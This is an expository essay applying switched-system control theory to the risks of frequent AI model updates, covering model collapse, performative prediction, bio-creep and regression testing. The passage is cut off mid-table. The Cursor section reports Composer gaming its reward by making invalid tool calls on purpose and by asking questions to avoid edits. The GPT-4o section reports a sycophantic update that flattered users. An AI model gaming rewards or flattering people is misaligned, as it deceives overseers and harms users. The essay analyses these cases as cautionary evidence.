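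In one version, no minimum hold time guarantees that the state comes to rest. Its speed is proportional to the square of its distance from rest, so a state half as far out moves a quarter as fast and takes twice as long to trace a half-size path of the same shape. Some schedule of switches keeps the state on a closed loop forever, and the same schedule with holds twice as long keeps it on a loop half the size. Repeated halving makes the holds longer than any set minimum. Long holds still help, because the state ends up within a limited region around rest that shrinks as the holds lengthen.

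In the other version, the speed grows only with the square root of the distance. Large disturbances now recover slowly, because one four times as big takes twice as long to trace the same shape. For any dwell time, small disturbances die out, but a large enough one can grow without limit. Someone who tested the switched system only with modest disturbances would find it stable but could not infer how it would handle a severe one.

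### Switching only on a clear margin

A gap between switching thresholds, called hysteresis, can enforce a dwell time without a clock. For example, a thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. If the room can warm or cool by at most one degree in ten minutes, at least 20 minutes must pass between switches. If both thresholds were 20 degrees, the heating might switch on and off every few seconds.

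*Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018) proves a general version. Its controller picks a mode that satisfies a safety condition with some margin and keeps that mode until the margin is nearly gone. If the state stays in a bounded region and moves at a limited speed, the margin takes at least some minimum time to disappear, which gives a dwell time.

Hespanha and Morse needed hysteresis for a different reason. Their supervisor is a program that chooses among several controllers for an imprecisely modelled process. Each controller would work if the process matched the model behind it, but nobody knows in advance which model is right. A fixed dwell time forces the supervisor to keep a bad choice for the full period, and the state of a nonlinear system can grow to infinity before the period ends. A rule that kept a harmful AI model in service for a minimum time would have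 a similar flaw.

Their supervisor scores each controller by how badly its model has predicted the process, with old errors gradually losing weight. It keeps the current controller until a rival's score, multiplied by 1 + h, is no higher than the current one's. If h is 0.1, the rival has to be about 9% better. If h is 1, its score must be half as high. With m controllers and errors that lose weight at rate w, this produces an average dwell time of

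ln(1 + h) / (mw)

For two controllers and a w of 0.02, that average is 2.4 time units when h is 0.1 and 17.3 when h is 1. Measurement noise raises the chatter bound, so it can cause more quick switches, but it does not change the average.

If every controller is known to be stable, it is simpler to block switching until the current controller has run for a minimum number of steps. In *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (Nakamura, Ito and Ishii, 2026), a learning algorithm proposes a controller at every step based on past costs, and a filter ignores the proposals until that minimum is reached. The state then stays bounded whatever the algorithm proposes. If each controller alone keeps the state within Kr<sup>t</sup> times its starting distance after t steps, apart from the effect of outside disturbances, the minimum must exceed ln K / ln(1/r). Modes A and B satisfy this condition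 with r = 0.7 and K = 4.41. The formula gives 4.2, so it correctly requires five steps.

### Staying within limits

A stable system's state can still move far from equilibrium before it returns, so showing that it stays within a safety limit takes a separate argument. When each mode is held for 12 time units, the first pair of spirals is stable, but a state that starts at (1, 0) reaches (0, −3.01) within half a unit. If safety requires |x₂| ≤ 2, the system breaks that limit before its first switch.

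That argument rests on invariant safe sets. An invariant safe set for a mode is a set of acceptable states that the mode never leaves once inside. If one such set serves every mode, any switching is safe. *Compositional Construction of Barrier Functions for Switched Impulsive Systems* (2024) proves this by induction, using a barrier function, which is positive at every unsafe state. Suppose the function starts at zero or less and no mode can raise it above zero. It is then still zero or less when the first hold ends. If the switch does not move the state, the second hold also starts with the function at zero or less, and the same reasoning applies to every later hold. The proof needs neither a dwell time nor a decay rate, but it does not show that the state will ever return to rest.

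Holding each mode longer before switching cannot create a shared set if none exists. Suppose a set contains the state under every slow schedule, starting from any point in the set. Holding one mode forever is a slow schedule, so no mode ever takes the state out of the set, and even the fastest switching is safe there. Switching between the spirals can send any state except the rest point to infinity, so their only bounded shared set is the rest point itself. In *Stability of Switched Affine Systems*, Della Rossa, Egidio and Jungers (2022) prove a more general result of this kind that also covers modes with different rest points.

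When each mode has only its own safe set, the state must be inside the next mode's set at the moment of the switch. *Hybrid Controller for Wind Turbine Generators to Ensure Adequate Frequency Response* (2018) uses this rule to switch a turbine's control mode, because a state that is safe under the current mode can be unsafe under the next.

The rule gives a second reason to wait. Suppose that mode 1 of the spirals is safe while 10x₁² + x₂² is at most 10, and mode 2 is safe while x₁² + 10x₂² is at most 10. The state (0, 3) is safe in mode 1, but mode 2's function equals 90 there, which is above its limit of 10. To guarantee that the state is in mode 2's safe set at the switch, mode 1 must run until its own function falls from 10 to 1. This takes ln 10 / 0.2, the same 11.5 time units as before.

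The two waits can differ. If mode 2 is instead safe up to a value of 100, every state in mode 1's set already lies in mode 2's, and the system can switch to mode 2 at once. Switching back may take 23 time units, because mode 2 may first have to bring its function down from 100 to 1. A single waiting period for both directions would be needlessly long for one or too short for the other. A switch only requires the state to be in the next mode's set, so someone who can measure the state can switch as soon as it enters that set. A waiting period is a substitute for that measurement.

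Athanasopoulos, Smpoukis and Jungers (2017), in *Invariance in Constrained Switching Systems*, give a small example that needs separate sets. One mode multiplies a number by −2, the other multiplies it by 0.25, and the rules forbid two doublings in a row. No single bounded set, apart from zero alone, is guaranteed to keep the number inside it, because a doubling may come next from any point in the set. Two sets are enough if the number must lie between −0.5 and 0.5 whenever a doubling is allowed, and between −1 and 1 just after one.

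Checking the state only at the switches can miss larger swings between them. If the spirals run with holds of at least 11.6 time units and start where the active mode's function is at most 10, the state is within a distance of 1 from rest at every switch but can swing out to about 3 between switches. For systems whose modes have different rest points, Della Rossa and colleagues likewise construct one region that contains the state at every switch and a larger one that contains it between switches. Safety limits have to leave room for the larger region.

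Longer holds also achieve less when modes have different rest points. Suppose one mode draws a number towards 0 and another draws it towards 1, each at a rate equal to the remaining distance. If the safe limit is 0.8, a number starting at 0 crosses it after about 1.6 time units in the second mode. Longer holds make matters worse here, while rapid switching with equal time in each mode would settle the number near 0.5. *Switching Among Feedback-Linearizing Output Sets (Melds)* (2025), which concerns controllers that track different targets in turn, similarly concludes that longer holds reduce the disturbance from each switch but cannot compensate for incompatible targets.

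## What carries over from one model version to the next

Rapid switching made the spirals unstable because each mode started from the state that the other had left behind. If every switch instead reset the state to one fixed starting point, each hold would be a fresh run of a stable mode, and nothing could build up from one hold to the next. An AI model would be reset in this way if it kept no memory, learned nothing from data that earlier versions had influenced, and served people who had never used those versions. It might still be faulty, but switching versions could not make it unstable.

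An update that erases part of the state also helps. Suppose each switch between the spirals halves both numbers in the state. The spirals' Lyapunov functions are sums of squares, so halving the state divides their values by four. This lowers the jump factor from 10 to 2.5 and the required hold from 11.5 time units to 4.6. If each switch kept less than about 32% of the state, no hold would be necessary.

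Instability requires more than state that persists across switches. With modes A and A′, the whole state survived every switch, but disturbances still died out because y affected x and x never affected y. A channel between AI versions can contribute to instability only if the versions respond to its contents and also change them.

The table lists the main channels. "Plausible" means that the case rests on how the products work rather than on a measurement.

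| What persists | How one version changes it | How the next inherits it | What makes it fade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Writes and edits entries | Reads the same entries | Expiry, deletion, correction | Partly measured |
| Code and documents | Writes and edits files | Reads them and builds on them | Rewriting | Plausible |
| Users' habits | Rewards some ways of working | Gets requests that reflect those habits | Experience with the new version | Measured outside AI assistants, plausible for them |
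| Prompts and tools | Has quirks that people work around | Runs with the old workarounds | Retuning | Plausible |
| Monitors | Supplies the outputs that people use to set alarm levels | Runs under the same alarm levels | Recalibration | Plausible |
| Training data | Produces text that ends up in the data | Learns from it | Fresh human data | Measured in experiments |

### Memory, code and documents

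Stored memory is usually kept outside the model's weights, so updating the model doesn't change it. *Memory as Metabolism* (Miteski, 2026), which proposes a design for personal knowledge stores that a language model maintains, describes replacing the model as just a configuration change. After five years, the store may look the same even though a very different model reads it.

How long an error stays in the store depends on the rule for keeping entries. In one design Miteski discusses, entries decay if the user does not return to them. This rule would soon clear an error that nobody uses, but it could preserve one that keeps turning up in answers, because each use helps keep it in place. Miteski proposes a regular audit that suspends the most heavily connected entries, reruns the queries that relied on them, and checks whether the results get worse, but gives no test results for it. *Towards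 trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists expiry rules among the safeguards for an agent's long-term memory, mainly to protect sensitive data. An expiry date would also limit how long an error lasts, unless a model copies the error into a new entry first.

The only part of this channel that has been measured is how much each version gains from its own notes. In Anthropic's card-game test, Fable 5 gained more than Opus 4.8 did. That result doesn't show that one version enlarges errors in another's notes. An update may even correct those errors, and Miteski lists better models as one of three ways a memory store gets corrected.

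If one model version writes a flawed function, the function stays in the project until somebody replaces it, which gets harder as other code comes to depend on it. The next version may also copy its style and assumptions. Documents can carry errors forward too. In *RADE*, a framework for judging whole deployments rather than single models, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) warn that an answer based on a stale document can look better supported because it has a citation. If an earlier version wrote the document, a later version that relied on it would repeat its mistake with a citation. An agent's context can also carry errors forward within a single session, over minutes rather than months.

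### Habits, workarounds and monitors

Someone who has learned that a model's legal summaries are reliable may stop checking them. If the next version makes more mistakes in summaries and fewer elsewhere, they will be checking the wrong outputs. The habit fades only as they discover the new mistakes, which may take longer than the few weeks in which many of Vercel's customers move to a new model.

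The mix of users can change too. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) models a population in which the size of each group depends on how accurate the current model is for that group. If a version serves one group badly and some people in that group leave, the next version may have less data about the group and serve it even worse.

Customers and the developer can create a loop when both correct the same fault, customers through their prompts and the developer through training. Suppose a model's answers are 100 words too long. Customers add an instruction that cuts 100 words, and the developer trains the next version to write 100 fewer words. The answers are now 100 words too short. If both sides then fully reverse their corrections, the answers are 100 words too long again, and the cycle can continue forever. The developer would end it by waiting until customers have added their instruction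 and then measuring the answers, which would already be the right length.

A monitor, a program that scores a model's outputs and raises an alarm above some level, can become less reliable after a model update even if the monitor is unchanged. Suppose harmful outputs have normally distributed scores, and the operator sets the alarm level to catch 95% of them. If the next version's harmful outputs score one standard deviation lower, the monitor catches only 74%. Abbas and colleagues describe the general problem as an update that silently changes behaviour an operator has already validated, and they recommend testing for such changes after each update. A badly calibrated monitor misses failures until someone recalibrates it. If the developer also trains the next version on the outputs the monitor flagged, this creates a feedback loop, because training no longer corrects the failures the monitor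 misses.

### Text that earlier models wrote

Text from AI models also reaches later models through training data. *Technohybridism* (2026), a conceptual paper, points out that people and institutions choose which machine-written text to keep, and that this text becomes future training data. One company's model can therefore influence another company's. A model influences its successor more directly when developers use it to build that successor.

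Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that indiscriminate training on generated data makes the rare parts of the original data disappear, which researchers call model collapse. In a very simple example, each model learns how often each word occurs in a text, then writes a new text of the same length for its successor. A word that occurs once has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next text. If it is absent, it can never return. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that the number of generations before a word disappears is roughly proportional to its count in the original text.

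Model collapse is a case of small losses adding up rather than instability from switching. The loss depends on the number of generations, not the time between them, so waiting longer between models helps only if developers use the time to collect fresh data.

Keeping the old data greatly reduces the error that builds up across generations. Suppose each generation estimates an average from 100 samples, then produces 100 new samples around its estimate with a standard deviation of 1. If the new samples replace the old ones, the typical error grows from 0.1 after one generation to 1.0 after a hundred, because the random errors accumulate. If each generation instead adds its samples to all the earlier ones, each new batch has less influence than the last, and the typical error never exceeds 0.13. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proves a limit of this kind for a simple type of model. In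 its experiments, accumulating data avoided collapse across a range of model sizes and designs.

Fresh human data, by contrast, reduce the error inherited from earlier versions. If 10 of every 100 samples in the replacement example are new and real, a tenth of the inherited error disappears in each generation, and the typical error levels off at about 0.23.

Later studies seem to disagree about whether such mixing is enough to prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one finding that collapse persists when real and generated data are mixed, and another that accumulating data only delays it. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. *Position* (2025), a review of 28 prominent papers, found at least eight definitions. One is that error grows without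 limit, and another is that extra data improve the model less than extra real data would. A model whose error is limited but has stopped falling has collapsed only in the second sense, so the limit in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* does not contradict the 0.1% result.

The remaining disagreement is about assumptions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) studies models whose parameters are set to make their accumulated data most likely. Under standard assumptions, these models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, if each generation has enough samples. Without those assumptions, collapse can be arbitrarily fast. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that learn from each other's output. A model in such a network that is trained entirely on generated text does not collapse if the text comes from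 a model with stable sources. Collapse depends on whether a model receives data, directly or through other models, from a model without stable sources.

These experiments and proofs show that the channel exists, but the size of the effect in commercial models is less clear. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations if each gets too little fresh real data. Myakala and Namburi (2026), in *SynthSentry*, found no loss of accuracy from generated text in a small fine-tuning check, but that text came from a single generation or from people imitating generated text. Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) separates the quality of individual outputs from their coverage of rare cases, because a model can lose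 coverage while keeping quality.

### Models that change the data they learn from

Models can also affect later training data by changing what people do. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model, the new training data includes outcomes that the old model helped cause.

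Whether repeated retraining settles down depends on three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model's parameters.
- β limits how much the slope of the loss (the measure of the model's error) can change when the data or the parameters change.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model, so a shift in the data moves the best model only a little.

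Perdomo and colleagues proved that each retraining multiplies the distance between any two possible models by at most εβ/γ. Retraining therefore converges to a single model if

ε < γ/β

They call that model performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back.

Suppose a model predicts a single number θ, and its prediction moves the actual outcome to 1 + εθ. For squared error, β equals γ, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. If ε is 0.5 and the first prediction is 0, retraining gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. If ε is 1.2, retraining gives 1, 2.2, 3.64 and ever larger numbers, even though each retrained model fits its own training data perfectly.

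In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½, and 1 otherwise. A model that predicts 1 produces the outcome 0, so retraining gives a model that predicts 0, which produces the outcome 1, and the predictions alternate forever. Each new model would pass a check against the latest data but be as wrong as possible after release. Slower releases would not help, because a model that keeps predicting 1 keeps producing 0.

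The remedies resemble those for model collapse. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), a share α of the data comes from sources that the model does not affect, which lowers the multiplier to (1 − α)εβ/γ. In the example with ε at 1.2, if a quarter of the data is independent, the multiplier is 0.9 and retraining converges.

Keeping old data helps too. If each model in the alternating example learns from all past outcomes instead of only the latest, the predictions are 1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on, approaching ½. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a more general result for any retraining method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. They show that, over the data the whole sequence of models produces, no single model would have done noticeably better on average than the sequence did. The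 proof assumes nothing about how people respond, so it holds even if they respond to the entire history of models. But the result covers only the average, so individual versions can still do badly.

Retraining can also converge to a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem whose only stable model has the highest loss of any model. If ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining always converges to that model.

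### Holding a model until people settle

The discussion so far has assumed that people respond to a new model immediately. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020), the data in each round depend on both the current model and the previous round's data. In switched-system terms, the deployed model is the mode and the current data distribution is the state. Here ε limits the influence of both the model and the previous data. If ε is below 1, the data distribution settles whenever a model stays in place.

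This suggests holding each model until the data have nearly stopped moving, and only then retraining. Brown and colleagues call the method delayed repeated risk minimisation. After the first round, it keeps the model for about

ln(gap / tolerance) / ln(1/ε)

further rounds. The gap is how far the data moved in the first round, and the tolerance sets how nearly settled they must be. If the gap is 100 times the tolerance and ε is 0.3, the model stays for about four more rounds.

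This is the closest result in machine learning to a dwell time, and its formula has the same form as ln μ / λ. In both, a disturbance shrinks exponentially during a hold, which must last until the disturbance has shrunk by a given factor. Here the decay rate λ is ln(1/ε) per round, and the ratio of gap to tolerance replaces the jump factor μ. This ratio depends on a tolerance that someone chooses, whereas μ is determined by the modes.

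More importantly, convergence doesn't require the hold. Brown and colleagues proved that retraining every round also converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is less than 1, and their bound on the time it takes is smaller than the bound for the delayed method. Getting within 0.001 of the final model instead of 0.1 triples the bound for retraining every round, but increases the bound for the delayed method ninefold. In their simulation of loan applicants, three groups learned of each new model at different speeds. Retraining every round always took less time, but the delayed method often needed fewer retrainings. Fewer retrainings matter if each release requires substantial resources, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) studies how few deployments are enough.

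Holding a model fixed until behaviour settles can even do harm. Let p measure how far people's behaviour is from its equilibrium, and let θ be the model's prediction of p. In each round, p becomes ap + bθ. Retraining sets θ equal to the latest p. If a is between −1 and 1, behaviour settles while the model stays the same. Retraining every round multiplies the error by a + b, while retraining only after behaviour has settled multiplies it by b/(1 − a). The error dies out if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, so the hold does harm when a + b is in that range and b/(1 − a) is outside it.

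| How people respond | a | b | Retrain every round | Retrain after people settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly, in the direction of the prediction | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Slowly, against the prediction | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| Swinging back and forth before they settle | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −0.28 |

In the first row, which Brown and colleagues use to show that retraining can fail, a hold only makes each step larger. In the second row, a hold makes a stable process unstable, because people's slowness had been reducing the effect of each retraining. A hold removes the instability only in the third row. A long enough hold always works for stable linear modes that share one rest point, but here each model has a different one, so retraining moves the rest point.

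A developer would therefore have to know how people respond before choosing a holding period. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that the response follows a fixed rule, or to measure how sensitive the response is.

Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, estimated the speed of one such response. They used data from SFpark, a San Francisco pilot that changed parking prices about every eight weeks to keep 60–80% of spaces occupied. On one block, about 95.9% of the old parking pattern carried over from each week to the next after a price change. At that rate, half of it would remain after 17 weeks and 5% after 72.

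Ray and colleagues then used these estimates to simulate better pricing rules. With a method that needs a model of how drivers respond, holding prices for eight weeks brought them close to the best level, although 72% of the old pattern remains at that point. Longer holds generally gave worse results on that block. Another method, which learns only from the results of each price, did better with more frequent changes. The best interval also varied from street to street.

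Customers who always use the newest Claude Opus have also faced a change about every eight weeks. If they adapted as slowly as those drivers, they would still have most of their habits from earlier versions at each change. They may well adapt faster, since many use the model every day.

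## What tests of one version miss when versions follow quickly

A version of Cursor's coding model may last only five hours, far less than eight weeks. At that pace, there would be 144 releases in 30 days. Even without the instability that alternating modes can produce, a check that works well on each release can still leave a bad result after all 144.

### Small losses against a moving reference

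Suppose a company releases a new version if it scores no more than 0.5% below the version it replaces. Even if every comparison is correct, 144 releases that each use the full allowance would all pass and leave the score at 0.995<sup>144</sup> of the original, or about 49%.

Losing 0.5% in every one of 144 releases is the worst case. If each release were equally likely to gain or lose 0.5%, the changes would mostly cancel, and the typical net change would be about 6% (0.5% times the square root of 144). Losses add up in full only if something pushes every version in the same direction. Pressure to cut costs can do this, as can training that rewards something other than what the company wants.

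A stricter limit is hard to enforce. To lose at most 5 points of a test score over 144 releases, a company can allow a loss of about 0.035 points per release. Suppose that on 10% of the test questions, one version is right and the other is wrong. With n questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √(0.1/n). With 1,000 questions, the standard error is one point, so random variation can easily mask a half-point loss. For a loss to equal two standard errors, the test needs 16,000 questions if the loss is half a point and about 3.3 million if it is 0.035 points.

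Medical statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep. A trial may show that a new drug is not much worse than the current one. If each new drug becomes the comparison for the next, the drugs can get worse from trial to trial. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied the same problem in diagnostic software, which is much easier to update than a drug. It measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients that the software identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy people that it clears). An update was acceptable if it improved at least one of the two and lowered neither by more than 5 points.

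In one of their simulations, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the next update did the reverse. Each update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but both measures were 1.25 points below their starting values after two updates and 12.5 points below after 20. This gradual decline through acceptable updates, called bio-creep, occurred consistently when updates were compared only with the latest approved version. Requiring each update to be acceptable against every version approved so far controlled the decline. Comparing updates only with the original version did badly in another simulation, because the software could lose all its later improvements and still be approved.

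### Rare misses over many releases

If each release independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful and still passing its check, the chance of at least one such release in 144 is 1 − 0.999<sup>144</sup>, or about 13%.

Frequent releases do not by themselves increase the expected time that users spend with a harmful version. Each of the 144 versions serves for 1/144 of the month, so the expected share of the month with a harmful version is 0.1%, the same as if one version served all month. The 13% chance of at least one harmful version matters if five hours of exposure can do irreversible harm, or if later versions inherit the fault. Cursor makes each version by adjusting the weights of the previous one, so a fault may well survive until further training or a person removes it.

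Misses also become more likely when people repeat a test until they get the result they want. If a harmful candidate has a 5% chance of passing, and its developer resubmits it with superficial changes for a total of ten independent attempts, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) simulated a less obvious version of this mistake, in which an auditor recalculates after every five test results and stops as soon as the update seems to meet the limit. The auditor's statistical method should wrongly approve 5% of borderline updates, but used this way it approved 33%. Methods designed for continuous monitoring approved at most 3.3%.

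Controlling errors across a whole series of releases requires each test to be stricter. Feng and colleagues set an error budget, which in their simulations allows an average of 0.2 bad approvals over a window of 15 time steps. Split evenly, that allows each test a 1.3% chance of error. Spread over 144 releases, the same budget allows only 0.14%, so the company must collect more data for each test or reject more genuine improvements. If the window never ends, the budget runs down until almost no update can pass. Feng and colleagues therefore let the company regain budget as old tests leave the window, so the guarantee covers each window but not the product's whole life.

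### Harms that appear after a version has gone

A safety test can record only the harms that appear before it ends. Feng and colleagues discuss a blood test for cancer, which its developer is evaluating against the diagnoses that doctors make within the following 30 months. If the developer updated the software every eight weeks, it would release about 16 more versions before it had full results for the first. Whether a blood test result was correct might not even be measurable, because the result affects what patients and doctors do next.

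Frequent updates also make it hard to tell which version caused a harm that develops slowly. If someone uses 16 versions over 30 months and is then harmed, their case provides little evidence about any one version. To separate the versions' effects, the company would have to keep some users on a single version for the full 30 months while everyone else moved on. Few companies do this, and it would be irresponsible if that version had a known security flaw.

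### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's coding model, Composer, is a real case of releases at this pace. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor updates it. RL is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version.
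2. Cursor converts billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these interactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights accordingly.
3. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions, meaning tasks that the new version does worse.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases it.

Cursor keeps the cycle to about five hours because training works best on data from the version being adjusted. Older data make training harder and increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. Slower releases would therefore carry their own risk unless Cursor also trained less between them. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours for Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit.

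Cursor measured the method's gains on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid low rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose, so the failure never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures.

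The other exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and it could not be penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain Cursor Tab with a simplified reward that shows why this can work. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and making no suggestion scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so making no suggestion is better whenever p is below 25%. Cursor wanted Tab to stay silent in those cases because bad suggestions distract programmers. But in an agent that people have asked to do a job, the same incentive favours asking questions over doing the work whenever the job is hard.

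Jackson and colleagues say that the exploit, left unchecked, makes editing rates fall steeply. Cursor caught it through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate. Jackson and colleagues do not report how the affected versions did on the regression tests, but comparing each version only with the one before could easily miss such a decline. If each version made 2% fewer edits than its predecessor, the editing rate would halve in a week. Each comparison would show only a small change, which might be mistaken for better judgement about when to ask, and the decline would be obvious only on a graph of the whole week.

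This drift accumulated through training and did not come from switching between versions. If Cursor had stopped releasing new versions, the latest one would have kept asking too many questions. Keeping each version longer would have slowed the decline, but only the change to the reward removed its cause.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real use makes exploits easier to catch than simulated training does, because people trying to get work done notice when a model cheats. Their method also benefits from quick feedback, since Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit, well before that version is replaced. But Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours or less often. Cursor may replace the version that started an eight-hour task before anyone judges the result. The argument that users will catch exploits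 also assumes that they dislike the behaviour, which is not always true.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The longer of OpenAI's two accounts of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes its checks on the update in detail.

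Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the finished model's mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its safety evaluations focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, and also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. Experts talked to the model, and a small number of ChatGPT users tried it in an A/B test. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experts thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. It gave the favourable results more weight than the experts' doubts and launched the model.

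The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours. In less than a week, many users had gone from the old version to the new one, then to the new one with a different prompt, and then back to the old one.

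The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

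Changes that are harmless separately can together reward flattery. Suppose the main reward subtracts 3 points for a flattering answer, and each of three changes adds 1.2 points for it. With any one or two of the changes, flattery still lowers the total reward. With all three, it raises the total by 0.6 points, which tests of each change separately would not reveal.

This fault came from a combination within one release, not from switching between releases. Unlike the instability of modes A and B, it was present in a single model, so an evaluation for sycophancy could have found it before launch. The appropriate response was a better test and a quick rollback.

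The update also shows how a short test can miss a slow harm. In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. A thumbs-up records how an answer feels at the time, so it can't show whether the user is better off a month later. Adding users to the A/B test, or collecting more ratings from each, would only have given a more precise measure of the same preference.

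Restoring the old model could not undo decisions that people had made on the new one's advice. Users' stored memories may also have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen cases in which they made it worse, although it had no evidence that they do so in general.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy to its release evaluations and promised to block launches over behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability, even when an A/B test looks good. It listed "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" among its lessons and promised to announce subtle updates. It had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be minor.

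### Regressions behind a better average

An update can make a model worse for many users while its average score rises. A negative flip is a question that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Usama and Qadir credit Yan and colleagues (2021) with early work on reducing such flips. If P is the share of questions that go from wrong to right and N is the share that are negative flips, the average changes by P − N, so the average alone doesn't show how large either share is.

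Usama and Qadir measured this in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each on extra medical or legal questions, then tested it on thousands of multiple-choice questions about other subjects, where the update was not supposed to change anything. All figures in the table are percentages of these multiple-choice questions, and the last two columns can be calculated from the two before them.

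| Model and update | Change in average | Switched between right and wrong | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | +1.1 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen, legal | +0.2 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Llama, medical | +0.8 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| Llama, legal | −0.5 | 11.8 | 5.65 | 6.15 |

After its medical update, Qwen scored slightly higher on subjects other than medicine, but it got about one in 30 of those questions wrong after previously getting them right. Random variation explains little of this, because fewer than 1% of the answers changed when Usama and Qadir reran the original models with the questions grouped differently.

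Most flips affect answers that the old version barely preferred. The medical and legal updates changed the answer 50–60% of the time when two options were nearly tied, but at most 0.4% of the time when the old version strongly preferred one. The same questions probably flip repeatedly over a series of updates, so new damage builds up more slowly than it would if each update flipped answers at random. But someone whose work depends on one of these questions may see the answer keep changing.

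Changes build up over several updates. Usama and Qadir gave each model four narrow updates in a row: the medical and legal ones, a rule for relabelling news articles, and a set of altered facts. On questions outside the intended scope of all four, the updated model's answers differed from the original's 19.0% of the time for Qwen and 41.1% for Llama. When they applied the same updates to Qwen in another order, the difference peaked at 56.3%. Training each new version to imitate its predecessor on ordinary questions reduced the final figures to 4.3% for Qwen and 5.8% for Llama.

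They also proved that the total change outside all the declared scopes is at most the sum of the changes that each update makes outside its own scope. If each update may change 5% of the answers outside its scope, that limit reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer rules out any amount of change. At Cursor's pace, 20 updates take just over four days.

These results come from fairly small models and mostly from multiple-choice questions. Open-ended chat is harder to check. Regrouping the prompts changed the substance of 11–21% of responses even when the model was unchanged, and no update could meet the certification standard in this setting.

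### Can small updates avoid a new assessment?

Between routine tests, a company may assess its models' risks in more depth. Companies' own frameworks define when such an assessment is due. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for the EU AI Act and SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety information. The table compares the triggers for a deeper assessment in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and SB 53.

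| Framework | What triggers a new assessment or report | What a change is measured against |
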